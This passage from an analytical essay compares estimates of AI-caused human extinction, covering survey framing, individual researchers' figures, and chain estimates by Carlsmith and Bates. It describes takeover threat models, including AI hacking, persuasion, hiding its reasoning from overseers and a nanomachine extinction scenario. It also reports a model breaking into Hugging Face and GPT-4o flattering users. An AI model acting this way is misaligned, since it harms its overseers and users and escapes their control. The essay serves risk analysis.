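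When AI researchers in another survey were asked an open question about their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. This is consistent with the 5% median, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which are much more likely.

People's views on policy also don't follow closely from their probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could take that position with a p(doom) of 1% or of 50%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts differed about eightfold on the chance of extinction from AI, but both would have given AI the largest share of any extra money for preventing such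 disasters.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The answer format can affect people's estimates even more than who they are. Around the time of the tournament, the Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction in two ways. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference.

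Because the form of the answer and the examples changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Both could plausibly have a large effect. A blank space followed by a percentage sign encourages people to answer in whole numbers, and 1% feels very small. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 would have to write 0.01%, and if they round it up to 1%, their answer is a hundred times too high. "1 in X" makes it as easy to write a million as a hundred. The examples give people a scale and may hint at what sort of answer the researchers expect.

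Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, and those in the tournament had months to think, but earlier estimates may still have influenced them. The background material on AI risk listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction ended up close to that, at 3%, while the superforecasters' was much lower. The experts may have stayed near the figure they had seen, or they and the earlier forecasters may have found the same arguments convincing.

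Misreading the answers can be as much of a problem as influencing them. LEAP once asked its members to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported their answers as the probabilities of slow or rapid progress. It corrected the mistake after readers pointed it out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ widely. Someone who expects a fifth of the panel to call progress rapid would answer 20% for rapid progress, even if they are sure that progress will be moderate.

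Language models learn from text in which people mostly discuss p(doom) in percentages, so the form of the question could affect them too. The September estimate appears as both 0.85% and 1 in 118, but one is just a conversion of the other. Testing whether the form mattered would require running the system again and asking for "1 in X" from the start.

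## Estimates by individual AI researchers

People on a panel all answer the same question, but people who give a p(doom) in a post or an interview choose which event to estimate, and most don't say what period their estimate covers. Axios warned readers that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society.

The table gives the best-known estimates, most of them from lists that Axios and Shendruk published in September 2026. Two of Hinton's come from *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the danger. MIRI is an institute whose researchers expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. The 50% estimate comes from *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), a TIME essay by a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

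| Person | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | The next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving (October 2026) | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton (quoted in 2025) | AI wipes out humanity | 10% | The next 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton (April 2024) | "The existential threat" | Over 50% | Not stated |
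| Geoffrey Hinton (August 2026) | Doom | 10% to 20% | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | 10% to 25% | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | Doom | 10% to 30% | Not stated |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Doom | Over 80% | Not stated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Doom | Over 95% | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | Doom | 99.99% | Not stated |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Doom | "A lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust | Not stated |
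| Paul Christiano (November 2026) | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists | 1 in 3 | One year, if nobody slows down |

Assuming that "end humanity" meant extinction, only Hubinger's estimate covers the same event and period as the September question. That estimate is at least 12 times the system's 0.85%.

Hinton's 20-year estimate covers the right event, and a little arithmetic shortens it to ten years. If the danger stays level:

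chance within ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^(10/20) ≈ 5.1%

That is six times the system's figure. It would be lower for anyone who expects most of the danger in the second decade.

Irving's 50% is harder to convert into a ten-year estimate. Irving wrote that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but the deaths could come later. It is also not quite clear whether the 50% assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. This probably makes little difference, because Irving says in the podcast interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* that he expects full superintelligence in two to three years. He therefore presumably puts much of the danger before 2036. Even if only a fifth of it fell before then, the ten-year chance would be 10%.

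The other figures have no stated time period, which makes a large difference to what they imply for the next ten years. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% covers the next thousand years and the risk is constant throughout, the chance for the next ten years would be about 9%, which is lower than Hubinger's figure. If it covers one century, the ten-year chance would be about 60%.

LeCun considers any estimate a wild guess and gave no number, but he thinks AI is a lot less likely to end humanity than a nuclear holocaust is to happen. If the chance of a nuclear holocaust is 1% a year, it is nearly 10% over a decade, and 0.85% could fairly count as a lot less. If it is 0.1% a year, it is about 1% over a decade, and LeCun must think the system's 0.85% figure is too high.

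Amodei's range can't be compared with 0.85% because it covers a catastrophic outcome, which needn't kill everyone. The blog essay *On AI Doom* presents Musk's 20% as a chance of human extinction, while Axios calls it only a p(doom). Shendruk's list also puts Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at more than 0%, which is consistent with every estimate in the table.

Christiano has mostly described the risk in words rather than numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" in September of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, Forbes Australia quoted Christiano telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Both statements concern disempowerment, and "high" might mean 15% or 60%.

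The one-in-three figure in the table comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month. It is the probability that a sufficiently powerful AI will exist, and such an AI might never harm anyone. Anyone who accepts both this figure and a 0.85% chance of extinction by 2036 must think that such an AI would have at most a 2.6% chance of killing everyone by then (0.85 ÷ 33.3).

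### How Hubinger's estimate changed in the retelling

Hubinger wrote on X, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Most people took this as the chance that AI will kill all humans, which is the natural reading. But the sentence before it expressed a belief that AI "could" kill all humans, so a very literal reader might take "it" to mean the chance that AI becomes able to do so. CBS News kept the "could" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

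The deadline suffered more. Besides Shendruk and The Irish Times, whose subheading put the odds on humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent", several smaller outlets moved it:

- Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, changed both the date and the speaker in the headline. The summary under the headline has both right.
- The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave the figure as "over 10% this decade".
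- The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) made the opposite mistake with Coxon, whose "end of the decade" became "within a decade".

The likely cause is that reporters put Coxon's deadline and Hubinger's, posted within a day of each other, in the same story.

If the chance of extinction were 10% by the end of 2030 and the danger continued at the same yearly rate, the chance would reach about 22% by September 2036. Readers of the wrong version would think Hubinger's estimate was about 26 times the forecasting system's, when his stated minimum is 12 times as high.

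*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduced the whole post and reported the ten-year period correctly. But the article's first paragraph gives 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger didn't state. If the 10% applied only without safeguards, Hubinger's overall estimate would be lower, because companies and governments might introduce some.

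### The reasons Hubinger and Irving give

The one reason Hubinger's post gave for the estimate was that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries that AI may soon improve itself until it becomes a threat to everyone. Hubinger didn't explain how AI would then kill people.

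Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), had published a fuller account ten months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff. The post is surprisingly positive about current models. Hubinger thought it a close call whether Claude 3 Opus or the median human would have better values after long reflection, and leaned towards Claude. If alignment only required training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, Hubinger would expect Anthropic to succeed, but worries that bad behaviour in later systems may not be easy to detect.

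Much therefore depends on whether good behaviour today is evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. One reader, replying to *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, argued that it is, because building today's systems has shown that intelligence doesn't always come with ruthless pursuit of a goal. The reader added that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, changes these tendencies only a little, so turning a benign model into a dangerous one would take a great deal of training. That seems a fair reason to lower the estimate somewhat. But it assumes that developers will keep using roughly today's methods, and a system that redesigns its successors might use different ones.

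Irving starts from what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the essay, four skills would be enough:

1. Hacking would let the AI take over computers and move between them.
2. Persuasion would let it get people to act on its behalf.
3. Concealment would let it hide its thoughts from the people watching it, which Irving considers increasingly common in the latest models.
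4. Planning and coordination would let many copies work together.

Irving thinks these are very close to skills that AI companies train for deliberately. Hacking is the best documented of them. Maxwell reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own systems had also carried out hacks.

The list makes it plausible that an AI could seize a great deal of power, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would kill everyone. An AI could persuade people to do physical work for it, which partly answers sceptics who think it would need strong physical abilities. But it would also need a reason to kill everyone, and Irving counts an AI's motivations and what people do to protect themselves as separate factors.

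Irving thinks the companies' safety plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects an important change when models pass human intelligence, so success with weaker models may not carry over. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

None of this leads to a particular number. "We have no plan" is as consistent with a 10% chance of extinction as with a 50% chance. Irving acknowledges that his 50% isn't meant to be precise, and uses it to signal that the most basic debates about AI are unresolved. But unresolved debates don't necessarily imply 50%. If three such debates each had an independent 50% chance of turning out badly, the chance of everyone dying would be 12.5% if that required all three to turn out badly, and 87.5% if any one were enough.

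### What insiders may know

For private evidence to explain the gap between the forecasting system's 0.85% and Hubinger's 10%, it would have to be about 13 times as likely to turn up if AI is going to kill everyone by 2036 as if it isn't. Evidence that strong would move the odds from about 1 to 117 (0.85%) to 1 to 9 (10%).

An unreleased model that secretly sabotaged research on its own alignment might be evidence of that strength. Faster progress probably wouldn't be, because progress could be fast in either case.

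Insiders have information that a web search can't find. According to Maxwell, as of early September Anthropic hadn't shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with safety testers outside the United States. Insiders also hear what their colleagues believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak cautiously to the press but express fear in private. If so, a program that reads interviews will underestimate how worried they are.

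They also know how their companies behave under pressure, which may matter as much as any technical secret. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, but never fake. Someone who has sat in the meetings is better placed than an outsider to judge whether a company would delay a product over a worrying test result.

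There are good reasons to doubt that a secret explains the gap, though. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, which would be odd if he had found something frightening in one. Most of the reasons in Hubinger's and Irving's essays are public, and so are some of the warning signs. In its August safety report, Anthropic described "early signs of potential acceleration" in AI research and was less confident than before that the risk was low. Nobody inside a company has observed a superintelligence, so insiders must predict what one would do from the same arguments as everyone else.

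In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he worried about climate change for years but dismissed AI extinction with the kind of argument that experts had answered long ago. After reading the public literature, he took the risk seriously but remained far too uncertain to recommend any position on it. This suggests that an intelligent outsider can come to take the risk seriously from the public arguments without settling on a probability. Gowers also mentions that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not considered extreme.

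### Self-selection and shared assumptions

People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to become alignment researchers, so an alignment team would contain many worried people even if the danger were small. Its members then spend years reading the same essays and talking to each other. Hubinger thanks 19 people for discussions and comments in his 2025 essay. If ten of them each estimated a 10% chance of extinction, that would be much weaker evidence than ten independent estimates.

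The opposite effect is also possible. Some people who find the danger unacceptable leave the companies, as Coxon did, or never join. Those who remain have a motive to believe their work is safe enough to continue.

Financial motives are just as ambiguous. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed, and Shendruk suspects that somebody usually benefits from the hype. A company may gain if people think its product is immensely powerful, but it's hard to see how Anthropic gains when its own head of alignment science announces that it has no plan. Amodei didn't disown the message either. According to paddo, he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Irving now works for Resolution, an organisation hiring people to align superintelligence, so he has a professional interest in the problem seeming urgent, but he presumably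 also took the job because he thought it was urgent.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observed that some of the most extreme views of the risk reached most people, partly because fear sells. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this filter can be. Suppose 1,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and 50 of them put extinction above 10%. If one in five of those 50 posts an estimate, and only one in a hundred of the others does, the public will see about ten high estimates and nine or ten low ones. About half of the researchers will seem to share Hubinger's view, when only 5% do. Concern does extend beyond a few people with large audiences, since more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter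 in July asking the US government for measures that would deliberately slow AI development, but we can't tell from their signatures how likely they think extinction is.

### The objection that the figures are guesses

Many critics think it's a mistake to look for the right number. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She objects that nobody has measured anything, that no agreed method exists, and that a method wouldn't help without data. On this view, the average of many experts' estimates is as baseless as the estimates themselves.

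*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) focuses more on how people interpret such figures. Gold argues that journalists and other non-technical readers assume that 10% from an "alignment science lead" is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Hinton partly agrees. He dismissed such figures on CNN as gut feelings, and told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. His own figures range from 10% to over 50%, which supports that last claim, though they may refer to different events.

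The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most systematic version of the argument in 2024, in the essay that Cotra later discussed. They argued that a probability could rest on past frequencies, a theory, or the judgment of people with proven skill, and that none of these supports an estimate of extinction from AI.

They are right that no direct frequency exists, and Shendruk fairly contrasts this with plane crashes, which have a century of safety data. But events with no record of their own usually belong to a wider class that has one. For example, a new type of rocket has never flown, but insurers know that first launches fail more often than later ones. With AI, people can choose among many such classes, and the answers differ enormously, so frequencies leave a very wide range of reasonable estimates.

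Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of humanity for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who predicts it, but not a very strong one, because nobody would survive to look back on a correct prediction.

The premise about theory is the strongest. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and the probability that it will hit the Earth. A theory of AI can show which questions matter, but none gives a comparable probability. Bensinger and colleagues argue that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and very likely to pursue the wrong ones, but "very likely" is their judgment rather than the result of a calculation.

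Shendruk overstates the evidence when she writes that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's. According to a survey paper she cites, AI researchers don't seem to be accurate forecasters across the range of questions they were asked. But in Todd's comparison, AI experts forecast recent AI progress better than the general public did. Her claim is true in a narrower form, since experts have shown some skill at predicting AI progress but no one has shown any at predicting extinction.

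### The replies

Even if all three premises were true, the probability wouldn't be zero. The lack of past extinctions to study is as much a problem for someone confident that AI is harmless, such as LeCun, as it is for Hubinger.

People who defend subjective probabilities reply that everyone acts on such beliefs, whether or not they write them down. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this approach between the world wars, defined a degree of belief by the bets a person would accept.

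Nobody can collect on a bet after humanity has ended, but the person who thinks extinction is more likely can be paid in advance. Suppose Anna puts extinction by 2036 at 10%, Ben puts it at 0.85%, and both can earn 4% a year on savings. Anna promises to pay $100 in 2036 if humanity is still here. She would need to save about $68 now to be certain of covering that, but she thinks there is a 10% chance she will never have to pay, so she estimates the promise's cost at about $61. Ben thinks the promise is worth about $67. If he buys it for $64, both expect to gain. The two probabilities therefore describe a real difference between Anna and Ben, even though neither is based on a frequency. The bet doesn't show that either belief is well founded, so it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint.

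Giving numbers also makes disagreements easier to see. Two people can agree with Christiano that there is a "meaningful risk", and discover only when they give percentages that one means 2% and the other 40%. Harford, though sceptical of p(doom), makes a similar point when he praises the psychologist Philip Tetlock for insisting that forecasters replace vague prophecies with measurable claims and deadlines.

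More fundamentally, Harford questions the purpose of these estimates. He notes that people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never considered that laptops and game consoles might supply it. Similarly, a government with a perfectly accurate p(doom) still wouldn't know whether to spend its money on alignment research or on defences against biological weapons.

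Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The result is the same whether the starting risk is 10% or 0.85%. But the starting risk affects how believable the reduction is, because 0.1 points is a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate and about an eighth of the forecasting system's.

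The critics' best remaining objection is that a single percentage doesn't show how easily new evidence could change it. One convincing result in alignment research could reasonably move Irving from 50% to 20% or 80%, whereas nothing anyone reads about a fair coin will change its 50% chance of landing heads. A range would show this difference, and so would a plain statement like Irving's that he isn't claiming precision.

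### A machine's guess

Someone who dismisses Hubinger's 10% because no data support it can't take comfort from the machine's 0.85%, since most of the same objection applies to it.

Software has the practical advantage that people can rerun it. Its owners could block pages that give other people's p(doom) and see how far the answer moved, which nobody can do with Hubinger. But people can ask Hubinger what he has seen inside Anthropic, and the program has no such firsthand information.

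Gold's worry about false authority may apply even more strongly to the AI system's estimate. Hubinger gave a round lower limit, "over 10%", which sounds like a judgment. The two significant figures in 0.85% make it look like a measurement, as if it could be distinguished from 0.84% or 0.86%, and "1 in 118" looks even more exact. The figure may have come from averaging several runs, which rarely produces a round number. But "around 1%, and quite possibly several times higher or lower" would describe the evidence better.

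## Estimates built from a chain of steps

Hubinger's "over 10%" and the forecasting system's 0.85% are both totals, so they don't show where the two disagree. A chain estimate does. The forecaster splits extinction into events that must all happen, gives each one a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

chance of extinction = P(A) × P(B, if A happens) × P(C, if A and B happen) × …

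Forecasters need to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an average advanced AI would have a 10% chance of defeating attempts to shut it down. An AI that has already escaped from its developer's computers is probably more capable than average, so the probability for that step should be higher than 10%. Forecasters who don't make this adjustment get an answer that is too low.

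### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at Open Philanthropy. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power against people's wishes and permanently disempower humanity. These systems, which the table calls "advanced systems", beat the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans.

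| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
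| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third premise particularly hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters. On the fourth premise, he thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid a mistake costing about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, but he also expected some developers to be careless and the others to face pressure to keep up with them.

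In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to over 10%. Even if the first two premises were certain, the product would be only 9.9%, so the revision probably reflects more worry about the later premises as well as faster AI progress. The total also varies widely with its inputs, from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

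Neither total is comparable with 0.85%. They cover disempowerment by 2070, which people might survive, rather than extinction by 2036.

### Bates and the typical case

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates used almost the same chain to make a point about averages. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject for the probability of each step, assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly everything. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an AI that nobody controls.

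Bates then treated each step as a distribution instead of a single number. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The resulting risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The simple average stayed around 15%, but the geometric mean was 1.6%.

The results are lopsided because one low answer lowers the whole product and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not change the result.

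Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if that is true, the simple average of about 15% is a better summary of Bates's simulation than 1.6% for deciding how much to worry. When nobody can tell which theory of AI is right, a few high estimates should count in full, as with the five invented runs.

Drawing each answer separately also assumes that the steps are unrelated, and Bates warns that the method breaks down if they aren't. Suppose there are two steps, and one person answers 90% to both while another answers 10% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 25%. A similar effect may explain why the respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%, higher than the product of their average answers.

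Like Carlsmith's figures, the 1.6% covers disempowerment, and Bates sets no deadline. Its closeness to 0.85% is a coincidence.

### An illustrative chain for ten years

A chain that ends in extinction by 2036 needs at least four steps. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vastly superhuman AI arrives by 2036 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
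| It is dangerously misaligned | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| It takes control | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Everyone dies by 2036 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| **Product** | **0.84%** | **10.8%** | **12.9** |

The product of the lower column is close to the forecasting system's figure, and the product of the higher column is just above Hubinger's minimum. Two people could hold these views and still find each other's estimate for every step reasonable. Moderate disagreements about the steps are enough to produce the whole gap because they multiply.

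Replacing only the first number in the lower column with the higher one raises the total from 0.84% to 1.26%, while replacing only the last raises it to 2.5%. In this example, disagreement about when superintelligence will arrive affects the total less than disagreement about what it would do with its power.

Someone who can't choose between the columns should end up with an estimate between their two results. If both values are equally likely at every step, the estimate is 3.8% when the steps are independent, and 5.8% when either all the lower values are right or all the higher ones are.

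### When vastly superhuman AI might arrive

The best evidence for an early arrival comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

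If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 an AI will be good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that AI could replace the research staff before 2029. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

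METR's result is less solid than the forecasts built on it suggest. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team weighed it. Lifland and colleagues used several methods that mostly point to 2027 or 2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods rely on data from the same company.

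Other experts expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most LEAP experts expected more than half of the panel to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050. AGI need not be vastly superhuman, so these experts would presumably put the first step of the chain well below 0.6. But they answered before METR's findings came out, and Todd found that most groups of forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress.

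A more fundamental objection is that self-accelerating progress is imaginary. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that nobody had observed any link in the usual chain from self-improvement to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. It attributed AI's smooth improvement to increased spending on computing power and found no turning point in the record up to 2025.

El Louadi's two graphs support this less than they seem to. In one, El Louadi calculated the line for AI's smooth progress from the growth in computing power, not from test results. The formula used predicts steady improvement, so the line couldn't have shown a speed-up caused by better research. The other graph compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but they had to shrink eventually because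 scores can't exceed 100%.

Events in 2026 have made part of El Louadi's argument out of date. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. El Louadi's description of current models as "narrow" is also hard to defend now that they forecast about as well as professionals and appear to be speeding up AI research. But people still direct the research, and no AI has yet set off the runaway self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good imagined in 1965. El Louadi was right about that, and also conceded that data up to 2025 couldn't rule out a later acceleration.

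After the November findings, 0.6 looks a little low for a ten-year period, but 0.9 leaves only a one-in-ten chance for all obstacles combined, including a technical dead end and an international ban.

### Whether it would be dangerously misaligned

Carlsmith worries mainly because developers select systems that do well on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding what the systems aim for. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks this problem already shows in a common form of training, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Harms says this pushes the model to tell people what they want to hear, even if it is false or bad for them. Such training led OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users. Harms thinks that no existing model is aligned, and that they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do much damage.

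El Louadi finds the same flattery reassuring, since a model that defers too much to people seems unlikely to overthrow them. Both interpretations are partly right, because flattery is good evidence that training can produce aims its designers didn't want but poor evidence that those aims will be dangerous.

The break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model is more serious, as are the hacks that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged. El Louadi's view that the models of 2025 showed only ordinary technical faults now looks out of date, but a break-in isn't necessarily an attempt to gain lasting power. El Louadi also claims that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude every year, but cites no measurements.

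The theory behind this step is that power is useful for almost any goal, so capable systems with very different goals would all tend to seek it. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this mathematically. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five objections to such theorems, including a well-known one from 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If the objections succeed, the theorems leave open whether advanced AI will seek power, and the argument depends on how real systems behave.

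There is also a practical case for optimism. Carlsmith thought that strongly penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. Bentham's Bulldog, the philosophy blogger Harms was replying to, gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will prevent catastrophic misalignment and, if it doesn't, another 70% chance that better methods will, which leaves a 9% chance of misalignment. At the other extreme, Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, gives a 95% chance in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. The questions differ slightly, but disagreement about this step is clearly far wider than the illustrative 0.35 and 0.5 suggest.

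### Whether it would take control

Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity if it had already caused a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Bates's respondents gave a similar step an average of 57%, and the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave it 76%. This was the only step on which those 14 differed much from the rest.

Besides using the skills on Irving's list, an AI seeking control could get people to work for it by paying or threatening them. But developing new weapons requires laboratories and time, and people might notice smaller failures and respond with product recalls, new laws or international bans.

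Much depends on whether those smaller failures come first. Soares doubts they will, because only a narrow range of ability would let an AI do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, and developers might pass through that range very quickly. Soares also expects governments to waste any warning they get. COVID-19 cost about $10 trillion, yet governments have not ended research that makes viruses more dangerous.

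Carlsmith replied that the reaction would be much stronger if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people. He pointed to the public response to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, accidents that did far less harm. The Hugging Face break-in hasn't halted AI development, which fits Soares's view a little better, but it was too minor to test Carlsmith's claim.

### Whether everyone would die by 2036

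This step makes the most difference in the illustrative chain, and it has the least evidence behind it.

Soares describes one way AI could end humanity quickly. An AI designs tiny machines, hires people over the internet to make the first parts, and lets the machines spread unnoticed until they are in everyone's blood. The machines then kill everyone at the same time. Soares thinks intelligence is the only thing missing, since living cells already build complicated machinery out of molecules. Carlsmith found it harder to describe how an AI could take over without such technology, engineered diseases or nearly unlimited hacking.

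Carlsmith suggests that an AI might kill people because they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources, or that it might, through indifference, destroy the air, food or water they need. But he notes that an AI could gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable services. Developers might even train away an AI's willingness to harm people directly but fail to remove its desire for power.

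The AI might also need people for a while. Today's power stations and chip factories depend on human workers, so an AI that killed everyone before it had enough robots could lose its electricity supply. That is a reason to wait, possibly until after 2036. But the AI would also have a reason to hurry if people could still build a rival AI.

The arrival date affects this step as well as the first. An AI that appeared in 2028 would have eight years to take over, replace human workers and kill everyone before the deadline, while one appearing in 2035 would have only one. A forecaster persuaded by Lifland and colleagues should raise the probabilities of both steps. In the lower column, changing the first step to 0.9 and the last to 0.4 triples the total to 2.5%.

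### Whether long chains understate the risk

People who worry about AI call the error they see in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy, which can make almost anything look unlikely if the list of steps is long enough. Harms explains that it has three parts. Forecasters don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier steps happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they tend to choose moderate probabilities for everything.

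Soares points out that if someone gives every step about 50%, a chain of n steps produces an estimate of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. He noticed the effect in his own estimates, which came to 77% with a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% with the full six steps.

The bias can also make extinction look too likely, if survival is the outcome with many steps. Harms imagines someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and answers 99% every time because it sounds reasonable. Together, those answers give a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Soares offers a shorter example in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives humanity a 22.5% chance of survival.

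Carlsmith answers that survival might not require all three of those things, so they don't form a genuine chain. Some events do require everything on the list, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. He accepts that his own product of probabilities is a lower bound, but doubts that the routes it leaves out account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

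That seems the right test to apply to each step. In the four-step example, a rogue AI can't cause extinction by 2036 unless it exists, gains enough power to kill everyone and then does so in time. The bigger danger is treating these requirements as unrelated. An AI that could take control despite worldwide resistance could probably also kill everyone, so a low probability for the third step doesn't justify a low probability for the fourth.

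### Whether vivid scenarios overstate it

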